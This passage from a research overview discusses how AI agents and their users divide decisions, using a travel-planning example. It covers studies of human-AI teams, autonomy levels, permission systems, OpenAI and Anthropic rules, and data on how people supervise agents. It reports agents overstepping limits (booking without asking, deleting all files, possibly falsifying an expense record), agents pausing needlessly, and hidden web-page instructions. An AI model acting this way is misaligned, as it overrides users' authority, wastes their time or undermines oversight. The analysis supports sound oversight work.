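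The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. Pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), so the pattern is not limited to older kinds of AI. Only 171 of the results include a score for the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of them cannot show whether a pair did better than both the person and the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

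We can learn little from these averages about a job like planning Ruth's trip. An experiment can be included in the comparison with the better partner only if the AI can attempt the task alone, with all the information it needs. An agent that doesn't know about the knee operation or the refund rule cannot produce the right itinerary, however capable it is.

### Later tests with language models

Newer experiments have found that a person and a model working together can do better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), 667 people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and people working with GPT-4o did better than both. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were doing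 more than copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI may protect people from its wrong answers. But the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so the conversation may not be the only cause of the difference.

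*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared different roles for the person. Sixty-nine participants each played a game of ordering stock for a shop under three arrangements. In all three, a standard formula recommended an order.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, with a recommendation from a language-model agent | 0.534 |
| Agent alone | 0.482 |
| Person, with only the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
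| Agent, with optional guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on the agent's recommendations when they had the final say over each order. For example, they noticed that some deliveries would never arrive, which the agent sometimes missed. When people could only send occasional guidance, the result was no better than what the agent achieved alone. The guidance may have come too late or been too vague to act on.

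People working with an agent can score higher on average than the people or the agent alone, even if no pair beats its better member. Suppose the agent scores 50, one person scores 40 and another scores 60. If the weaker person copies the agent's advice and the stronger person ignores it, the pairs score 50 and 60, which only matches the better member of each. But the pairs average 55, while the agent and the people each average 50 alone. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many individuals did better with the agent than they or the agent would have done alone. The share was at least 30% to 60%, depending on the product.

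In coding, people seem to contribute most by setting the direction. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments with 737 people. Groups did best when people wrote the instructions and an AI evaluated the results. When an AI wrote the instructions, performance often collapsed.

### When more collaborators make things worse

A person's knowledge can improve the result only if it reaches the finished work. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested this in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* by adding simulated colleagues to an agent in Collaborative Gym. The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data in 1,482 sessions across 13 team designs. One simulated colleague had private instructions to focus on variables and calculations, while the other had instructions to check the meaning of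 the question and the strength of the evidence.

| Team | Ordinary workspace | With shared memory and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The team of three exchanged more messages than the teams of two but did worst. In one session with the data specialist, the agent had to find the century in which copper first peaked. The specialist asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request. The agent smoothed the data, picked the wrong peak and answered the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th.

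The second column shows the results for teams with more structure. Before starting, these teams wrote down who knew what, what evidence the answer needed and which actions needed whose approval. The environment then enforced those approvals. For the team of three, the written record alone raised the score from 0.63 to 0.69, while approvals assigned in advance raised it only to 0.64. Combining the two raised it to 0.76, but sessions took about 18 messages instead of 6. Real colleagues might find that many messages a burden.

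Each score has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The simulated colleagues were also weaker partners than their job titles suggest. DeepSeek V3.2 played both them and the agent, and their instructions listed what to pay attention to but included no facts that the agent lacked. The study is therefore better evidence about how much coordination can hurt the result than about the value of expertise. If one colleague had known something essential about the dig, the agent could not have scored so high working alone.

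### Why a low rate of involvement is ambiguous

As agents improve, they can finish more of a task without consulting anyone. That may be appropriate when people have nothing to add, but the agent may also be ignoring a partner who could have helped.

How often an agent involves a person does not show whether it asks about the right choices. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices for Ruth, and 30 of them depend on something only she knows. An agent that asks her about exactly those 30 divides the work well. An agent that asks about 30 choices at random involves her just as often, but on average it asks about only 9 of the choices that need her knowledge and guesses the other 21.

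*HAS-Bench* (2026) reports a likely case of an agent neglecting human help. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, delivered a proposal on 87% of research tasks while using very little human input, and none of its proposals met the standard for acceptance. A much weaker agent, running Llama 3.1 8B on coding tasks, used nearly four times as much human input but gained nothing from it because it could not carry out the work. Frequent human involvement can therefore be a sign of a weak agent as well as of good judgment.

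Separating the two readings requires knowing what the agent can do alone and varying how much the person can contribute. Li, Liu and colleagues did both with a maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?* (October 2026). An agent and a person each control a figure, and the round ends when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure moves per turn. The agent can move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The agent sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

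The researchers set the starting positions so that the shortest route was five moves for the agent and seven for the person, five for both, or seven for the agent and five for the person. Four models each played ten mazes from all three positions with each of four people, for a total of 480 rounds. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first turn.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent closer | Equal routes | Person closer |
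|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

Averaged over the three positions, Command R gave the person the first turn in 42.5% of rounds and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.5%. By that figure alone, Command R looks like the more collaborative partner. Li and colleagues instead measure selectivity, which is equivalent to

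involvement when the person is closer − average involvement in the other two positions

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 82.5 points and Command R scores 0. The three capable models involved the person mainly when it saved moves, while Command R involved the person regardless of who was better placed. More than half of the moves Command R made or recommended led no closer to the exit, and its teams finished within the ten-turn limit in only 17.5% to 45% of rounds, depending on the position.

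No model opened a round by handing over the move without a recommendation, and the models rarely did so later. That is sensible in this game, because the agent can see the way out and the person can't. But it also means the person mostly supplied a better-placed figure, not knowledge or judgment. The agent could tell from the map when that figure was useful, whereas Ruth's agent has nothing comparable to show it when her knowledge would help. HiL-Bench found that models often fail to notice that they are missing something only a person can supply.

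The evidence has other limits. The four players were authors of the paper, and the models were told that their partner was a "teammate" but not that it was a person. Nobody played the maze alone, so the study cannot show whether the pairs achieved complementarity. Command R, a 2024 model that answered without written reasoning, is the only weak model in the comparison, so its lack of selectivity could have causes other than low ability at mazes.

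### Fewer corrections from the user

In programming, stronger agents do seem to need less help. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 recorded coding sessions, 48 of them from *SWE-chat*, into repeatable tests. A simulated user starts with the original request, then steps in only when the agent's progress calls for one of the original user's later messages. The researchers count how much correcting it does:

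user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of hints that something may be wrong

A new requirement or an ordinary question does not count as a correction. In these June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38, and MiniMax M2.7 passed 40% with a score of 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between pass rate and correction score was −0.92. Without MiniMax, it is still about −0.81.

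Much of the link between fewer corrections and better results is expected, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives the user less to correct. But a low count could also mean that the user stopped checking. To catch this, *SWE-Together* has a separate judge grade the final code against a fixed list of goals. When corrections fall and this grade rises, the agent is probably doing better work. If corrections fell but the grade did not rise, the user would be missing problems.

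The simulated user cannot interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn or edit the code, and it never gets bored and stops supervising. Four people who compared its sessions with real ones mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, so its messages were hard to tell from a developer's. This comparison is better evidence that the wording is realistic than that real developers would notice the same errors.

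Corrections also measure only one kind of involvement. An agent that needs few corrections may still have failed to ask a necessary question, and a user who makes none may have contributed a great deal in the opening request. Even when involvement improves the result, whether it was worthwhile also depends on the person's time, which *SWE-chat*'s cost comparison did not fully include.

### Decisions that belong to the person

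All of these comparisons measure a person's involvement only by whether it improves the result. By that measure, there is no reason to involve anyone if the agent does as well alone. That is right for a choice such as which train search to run first, but Ruth should get to decide between the harbour and the old town whether or not she chooses well, because that choice belongs to her.

If she wanted to choose the hotel herself and the agent booked one without asking, it took a decision that was hers, even if it had read a thousand reviews and picked the hotel she would have enjoyed most. The same applies if her employer has the right to approve the spending and the agent does not ask. Li and colleagues similarly warn that their maze results do not justify reducing people's authority over decisions with real consequences.

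When a person is owed a say, her involvement has to be measured differently, because an average score can't show whether she got it. For Ruth, a researcher would list the decisions reserved for her and check whether the agent brought her each one before it became hard to reverse, with the facts she needed and a real chance to refuse. The agent should bring her these decisions even when it has the better information, so selectivity is the wrong test here. Ruth can delegate a decision, but the agent can't infer her permission from its own skill.

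Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 analysis that the weaker comparison from the start of this section, between the pair and the person alone, makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If Ruth has to choose the hotel herself, leaving the choice to the agent is not an option, so the useful comparison is between how well she chooses with its help and without it.

A person's ability to choose can change over time. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested programmers who had worked with coding agents and found that the agents raised productivity but harmed the programmers' understanding of their code. A developer who must approve a change to a payment system needs to understand it, and no one can tell from the quality of the finished code whether they do.

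## How designers divide decisions between agent and person

Ruth's agent needs a way to bring her the decisions she wants to make herself. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), described ten levels of automation, ranging from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job. Near the middle of the scale, the computer picks an action but carries it out only if the person approves. One level up, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. One level above that, it acts and then reports what it did.

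A scale like this gives the whole job one level. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a job into four parts that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Ruth's agent, for example, could be highly automated in every part except the decision. It would collect every hotel price in Genoa, work out what each hotel would cost with taxis, let her choose, and then make the booking.

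### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues return to a single scale for language agents, but they define each level by what it leaves the user to do.

| User's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | How the user can steer or stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | When the user wants help, or to suggest an action | Runs the whole task; the agent carries out a suggestion only after approval |
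| 2. Collaborator | Both | Often, while each works on their own part | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which revises its plan after feedback | For preferences, expert knowledge and direction | Pauses the agent and requests changes by message, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent, which shows its plan for information only | When it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Chooses beforehand which actions require approval, then accepts or rejects them |
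| 5. Observer | The agent | Never | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

An observer can intervene only by stopping all of the agent's work. If Ruth saw the agent about to book a noisy room, she could switch it off, but that would end the train search too. As a consultant, she could pause the agent, ask for a quieter room and let it carry on. As an approver, she could reject the room if she had put hotel bookings on the list of actions that require approval.

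To isolate the effect of autonomy level, Feng and colleagues describe the same agent at five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 2, where the user is a collaborator, the agent reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides to skip it. At level 4, where the user is an approver, the agent asks for any login it needs and ignores articles it still can't open. The two reports might have the same gap, but the approver may not know about it.

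The versions also settle the report's format differently. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a casual document with bullet points, asks for confirmation, and offers other formats only if the user says no. Approving a suggestion is quicker than describing what you want, but it makes the agent's choice the starting point. Ruth, for example, might accept an adequate hotel near the station without learning that there was a quiet one by the harbour.

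Feng and colleagues match the level to the situation and don't treat a higher level as a better one. They suggest level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who are learning a skill, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They see a use for level 5 mainly in closed test environments, or where a user's involvement would make the result worse.

### How far autonomy is a free choice

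Feng and colleagues claim that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The claim is most convincing when developers want less autonomy, because a harness can make any agent ask before each step, however capable the model is.

Developers can also change who leads the work without changing the model. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 32 people use the same GPT-4o system in two arrangements. In one, the person broke the task into parts and asked the AI for help. In the other, the agent ran the work and asked the person for particular judgments, facts or permissions. Half the participants planned trips and half wrote story outlines, and everyone tried both arrangements in varying order. When the agent led, performance was better, and people reported less workload on the kind of task that AI handles well.

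The sessions lasted 15 minutes and used a model from 2024. The leading agent also had a profile based on each participant's questionnaire answers, so some of the gain may have come from knowing more about the person. Still, the experiment shows that the division of work affects the result even when the model stays the same.

A developer can also give an agent more autonomy just by removing checks, but whether the agent then does good work depends on its capability. At the middle levels, an agent that consults its user has to notice when it needs something from them, and the models in HiL-Bench's April 2026 tests often didn't. A developer who chose level 3 for one of those models would in practice have had something closer to level 5, because the model wouldn't ask about gaps it hadn't noticed. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and say that strong capabilities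 make agents more effective at every level.

### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would tell other developers and agents the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level, called an "autonomy case". The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Because the certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding a tool that can modify a database.

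Certificates can help assess risk. Under their safety frameworks, some AI companies assess whether a model can complete a dangerous task on its own. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone is hardly more dangerous than one that needs a user to click "approve" along the way. Certificates could also help people who combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would stall waiting for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer them.

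The proposal depends on a way to measure an agent's level, and that measurement does depend on the agent's capability. In the test that Feng and colleagues sketch, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level.

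Suppose an agent plans 60% of trips successfully alone, 80% with approvals, and 95% with both approvals and advice. The same design would be at level 5 if the threshold were 50%, level 4 if it were 75%, and level 3 if it were 90%. A better model in the same harness could also move the agent up a level.

The test also doesn't distinguish between two reasons an agent may need a user. One agent may fail alone because it picks bad hotels, and another because its harness blocks payments without approval. Both might be rated level 4, but only the block limits what the agent can do. A certifier could test that limit by playing a user who never replies, or who rejects every payment, and checking that no payment goes through. If users can switch an action from "ask me" to "always allow", the certifier would also need to test the most permissive setting.

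### Why one level doesn't fit a whole agent

Even a reliable measurement would give Ruth only one level for a trip that involves very different decisions. Suppose planning the trip takes 55 searches and five actions that spend money or send out personal data. Approving all 60 actions at 20 seconds each would take her 20 minutes, while approving only those five would take less than two. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, also warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming all of them.

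Level 4 partly solves this, because the user can list the actions that require approval. But then the division of decisions depends mostly on the list, and the level indicates little about what is on it. One level 4 agent might ask before logging in to a website but choose the neighbourhood without asking, while another might do the reverse.

Dividing the job into four parts, as Parasuraman and colleagues did, also doesn't settle which decisions to leave to the agent. Buying a 4-euro museum ticket and paying 400 euros for a hotel both count as acting. Gathering information can also do harm. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. The agent finds a page that offers an instant answer if it puts the person's social security number and income into a web address. Looking up the answer this way would send that information to a stranger. The Model Spec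 therefore counts a web request that contains sensitive data as a side effect, along with purchases, emails and deleted files.

### Criteria for single actions

A designer can instead look at each action and ask:

- whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost
- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether the agent or the person has the knowledge to get it right
- whether someone can check the result in time
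- whose choice it is

Harm, reversibility and checking belong together. The ask-or-act rule compares the cost of a question with the chance of a wrong choice and the loss *L* that would follow. For an action that someone could undo, that loss is roughly

*L* = *d* × *u* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

where *d* is the chance that someone notices the mistake in time, *u* is the cost of undoing it, and *h* is the harm if nobody does. Suppose the agent books the wrong hotel with free cancellation until the day before. Cancelling takes about 10 euros' worth of Ruth's time, and missing the deadline wastes 400 euros. If the agent shows her the booking and its deadline, and she has a 95% chance of catching the mistake, *L* is about 30 euros. If the confirmation goes to a folder she seldom opens and the chance is 50%, *L* is 205 euros. The booking terms are the same in both cases, so it isn't enough for a designer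 to know that an action is reversible.

Knowledge affects the chance of a wrong choice, but the ask-or-act rule does not account for who owns the choice. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their agent calls on a person when it lacks the ability, the information or the authority to proceed. It needs authority for decisions that require someone's explicit responsibility or permission. Ruth makes the choices that belong to her unless she has delegated them, and the agent applies the ask-or-act rule to the rest.

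The table applies the criteria to Ruth's travel agent.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Who has the knowledge? | Can someone check it? | Whose choice? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Nothing to undo, if the search contains no private data | Wasted time | Agent | Yes | Agent's | Act without asking |
| Holding a seat | Yes, if the hold is free and expires by itself | Small | Agent knows what is available; Ruth knows her dates | Yes | Agent's, within her dates | Act, then report the hold and when it ends |
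| Paying | Depends on the terms | Up to the whole budget | Ruth knows the refund rule | Yes, if she sees the terms first | Ruth's, and her employer's for the hotel | Ask, unless a rule she has set covers the payment |
| Cancelling | Often not, because the seat may sell or the price may rise | Can exceed the original price | Ruth knows whether her plans have changed | Only that it happened, not that it was wise | Ruth's | Ask, except for holds the agent placed itself |
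| Sharing passport data | No | Misuse of her identity, possibly years later | Agent can check the recipient; Ruth knows what she is willing to share | Hardly, because nobody can see what the recipient does with it | Ruth's | Ask, naming the recipient and the data |

Cancelling a ticket can be harder to reverse than paying for one. Suppose the agent finds a train that is 10 euros cheaper and cancels Ruth's old ticket before it buys the new one. If the cheaper seat sells in between, Ruth may have no train. The agent could avoid this by buying first, but she would then pay for both tickets if the old one turned out not to be refundable.

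Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Ruth might let the agent book any train under 40 euros without asking. Twenty tickets at 39 euros each would satisfy that rule and spend 780 of her 900 euros. She needs a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase, and perhaps on how many tickets the agent may buy for the same journey.

### Permissions and approvals

Fixed permissions are the simplest way to put such a table into practice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how users of the Claude apps can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The harness can enforce these settings, so they hold even if the model misinterprets the request or loses an instruction when a summary replaces the conversation.

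Permissions for whole kinds of action work less well when the risk depends on the details. Permission to pay, for example, covers a payment of 400 euros as well as one of 4. The Model Spec suggests a more detailed record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any limits on particular tools. A program can check all of these before it runs a tool. The record also has a free-text field, which could hold a condition such as "nothing with steep steps", but the harness would then depend on a model to judge from a hotel's description whether the hotel meets it.

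Approving single actions lets Ruth see the actual price and terms before she commits, but it doesn't give her a good view of the whole trip. She might approve a cheap train that arrives in Genoa at two and, an hour later, approve a supplier meeting at one. Each request would look reasonable by itself, and the conflict would show up only in the itinerary.

### Approving a plan

Anthropic observes that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval slow people down, and people sometimes stop paying attention to them. Claude Code therefore has a Plan Mode, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before acting. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole, and still step in later. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where it finds users most want to exercise judgment.

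Anthropic gives no figures for this. The *SWE-chat* logs offer some indirect support, since users who interrupted their agents often did so just after the agent finished planning. This suggests that many of them read the plans, but it doesn't show whether they caught the mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some plans and comparing how many errors people catch, and how long they take, when they approve plans, single actions, or both.

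A plan also can't include what nobody knows yet. When Ruth approves "book a hotel near the harbour", the agent may not have found out that the only free room is non-refundable. As HiL-Bench showed, agents find many gaps only once they start exploring, so a plan approved before then still has those gaps.

Ruth's approval is more useful if the plan states conditions as well as steps. "Book a refundable room for under 110 euros a night, on a flat street, and come back to me if there isn't one" specifies what she has authorised and when the authorisation ends. The harness could check the price and refund terms at payment, so she would see a second request only if the agent couldn't meet the conditions. In the inventory experiment by Baek and colleagues, people improved on the agent's recommendations when they settled each order but not when they sent occasional guidance, which is a reason to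 keep some control over single decisions too.

### Authority that changes during the task

Authority can also grow or shrink while the agent works. The Model Spec requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or using data), and when it must pause. The scope may be built into a product, or the agent and user may agree on it at the start. If the agent later finds that it can't finish within the scope, or that a wider one would give a much better result, it has to ask. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

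In OpenAI's example, a user tells an agent to book a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, using a saved travel account. The agent asks the user to confirm that it will assume non-stop flights, book three nights, spend at most $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours.

The user had mentioned neither non-stop flights nor a budget. One "yes" would therefore authorize the agent to act on two guesses, and someone in a hurry might agree to $4,000 without thinking about the sum. The list does at least show the user the guesses. To make them harder to miss, the agent could list its assumptions separately from what the user said, or ask for the budget without suggesting a number.

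Limits are harder to enforce when an agent delegates work. Under the Model Spec, any agents it brings in must work within the same scope and obey later changes, including a request to stop. Suppose Ruth's agent has three sub-agents book the hotel, trains and museums, and copies her 900-euro limit to each. All three could stay within it and still spend 2,700 euros between them. The harness has to keep one shared total, and if Ruth lowers the limit halfway through, all three have to receive the new figure before any of them pays again.

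Widening the agent's scope calls for stricter safeguards than narrowing it. Ruth may lose money if the agent mistakes a message for permission to spend more, but she usually loses only some time if it mistakes one for an instruction to stop. A harness can therefore reduce the agent's autonomy on any plausible sign that she wants it to, and require clear confirmation from her, not from a web page or another agent, before increasing it.

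### What OpenAI tells its models

More than one party sets these limits. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, considers who could have prevented an agent's mistake. The company that deployed the agent could have required explicit approval, and the user could have refused to let it make purchases. The model's developer also sets limits by training the model to follow certain rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

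OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules on scope and side effects to September 2025, after the launch of ChatGPT Agent. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, both were "root" rules, which no developer or user can override. An agent should prefer actions it can undo itself, and it should take precautions before an irreversible one, such as making a backup or doing a trial run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back.

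The same version tells models to avoid trivial questions by assuming that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. This default is sensible for museum opening hours, but it would fail Ruth because an average traveller can climb the stairs. The more unusual a person's needs are, the more often the agent will guess wrongly without noticing that it has guessed.

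OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document. The rules therefore don't prove what an agent will do.

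Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. One change moves the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Ruth, for example, could always have authorised a non-refundable booking. Models must still treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test.

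The new version also has a section on oversight. Under it, a model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, keep its actions easy to follow, and report signs that oversight has failed. The model also may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. For example, if Ruth's agent may not make payments, it may not have another agent make them.

Another passage allows the model to point out information or consequences that the user has overlooked. But the model should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Even if Ruth's agent were nearly certain that she would pick the harbour once she read about the noise in the old town, it should tell her about the noise and let her pick.

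### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgment about when to stop. During training, it places Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

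In Anthropic's example, Claude is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't have the limit or any other rules that might apply, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. No rule required it to ask at that point. Resubmitting a lower amount might have got the claim through, but would have falsified the record.

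Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more, and offers this as evidence that the training works. But complex tasks probably contain more to ask about. Without a comparison with a model that lacked this training, it's unclear from these figures what the training added. It's also unclear whether Claude asked about the right things. As with the training in HiL-Bench, rewarding a model for pausing could also teach it to pause when the missing information doesn't matter.

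### Fixed rules or the model's judgment

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the new Model Spec may have widened the gap. Both companies combine the two approaches in their products. In Anthropic's receipt example, the harness might include a rule that Claude flag anything over a hundred dollars, and OpenAI's models have to judge which details they can safely fill in.

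A fixed rule lets Ruth know in advance what the agent will do. If the harness blocks payments over 40 euros, it does so on every trip, regardless of the model's confidence, its mistakes or any instructions hidden in a web page. The rule also doesn't rely on the agent's estimate of its own errors, which was far too optimistic in the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

The argument about authority is even stronger. If an agent may exceed its scope whenever it believes the user would benefit, the user's limits hold only as long as the agent agrees with them. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids out-of-scope actions even when they seem to be in the user's best interest. It applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, which models should keep in mind when they interpret their instructions but never act on directly unless told to.

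The main objection to rules is that nobody can write one for every case. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant had to understand what the person meant, because a permission to delete files wouldn't have prevented the mistake, and a ban on deleting would have stopped it from removing obvious rubbish. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version, argues that a purely rule-based approach will fail as models become more capable. Mowshowitz also complains that many examples in the new version have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about the hard cases, where it needs guidance.

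An agent's judgment is most useful for noticing problems that no rule mentions, such as an unknown expense limit, while rules are most useful for stopping actions that the agent has wrongly judged to be fine. A designer can use both by letting the agent pause when no rule requires it, but never skip a pause that a rule does require. Ruth's agent would have to ask before any payment over 40 euros, and it could also ask about a 12-euro ticket if something about the seller looked wrong. If it misjudged the seller, she would lose at most 12 euros on that ticket, and the limit on total spending would cap her losses from repeated mistakes.

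This arrangement can cause the agent to miss opportunities the person would want it to take. Suppose the agent is holding the last refundable room in Genoa, the hold expires at noon, and Ruth is on a plane. A good human assistant might pay and explain later. An agent that keeps strictly to its scope would let the room go, even if it correctly judged that she would want it. Ruth can reduce that risk by authorizing the agent in advance to act without her: "If a hold is about to expire and you can't reach me, take the room, as long as I can cancel it for free."

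## How people supervise agents in practice

Even with good rules, Ruth still needs to do some supervising. She can approve an action before it happens, monitor the agent while it works, or interrupt it when something goes wrong.

When an agent books travel for a user and asks her to approve a payment, she has to judge from a short request what will happen if she agrees. If forty requests arrive in an afternoon and the first thirty are fine, she may approve the rest without reading them. Monitoring the agent instead doesn't delay it, but she will miss errors unless she keeps paying attention and knows what a good itinerary looks like. Interrupting the agent helps only if she does it before the action is complete, and a payment can go through in a second.

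### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how people supervise Claude Code and how much oversight other companies' agents running on its models have. It could follow whole Claude Code sessions. For the other agents, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which outside software uses Claude. The API sample covers many more kinds of work but shows only single actions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data, and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand.

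The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because it rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al.) reports a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes for Claude Code in newer data, though for a different group of users.

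On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every action.

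That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they pay as much attention as before. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which does not count as an interruption, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. The rate could therefore rise even if people caught fewer mistakes.

The data also cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether their supervision changed.

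Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, instead explains repeated approval as a result of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

The February figures also describe a product that has since changed. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and people had to turn this off themselves. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a program checks the agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

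### What expertise adds

A person can have used an agent hundreds of times and still know little about the task at hand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could rank as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

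On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. An expert's message led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice's.

Much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas without the adjustment the number of actions more than doubles.

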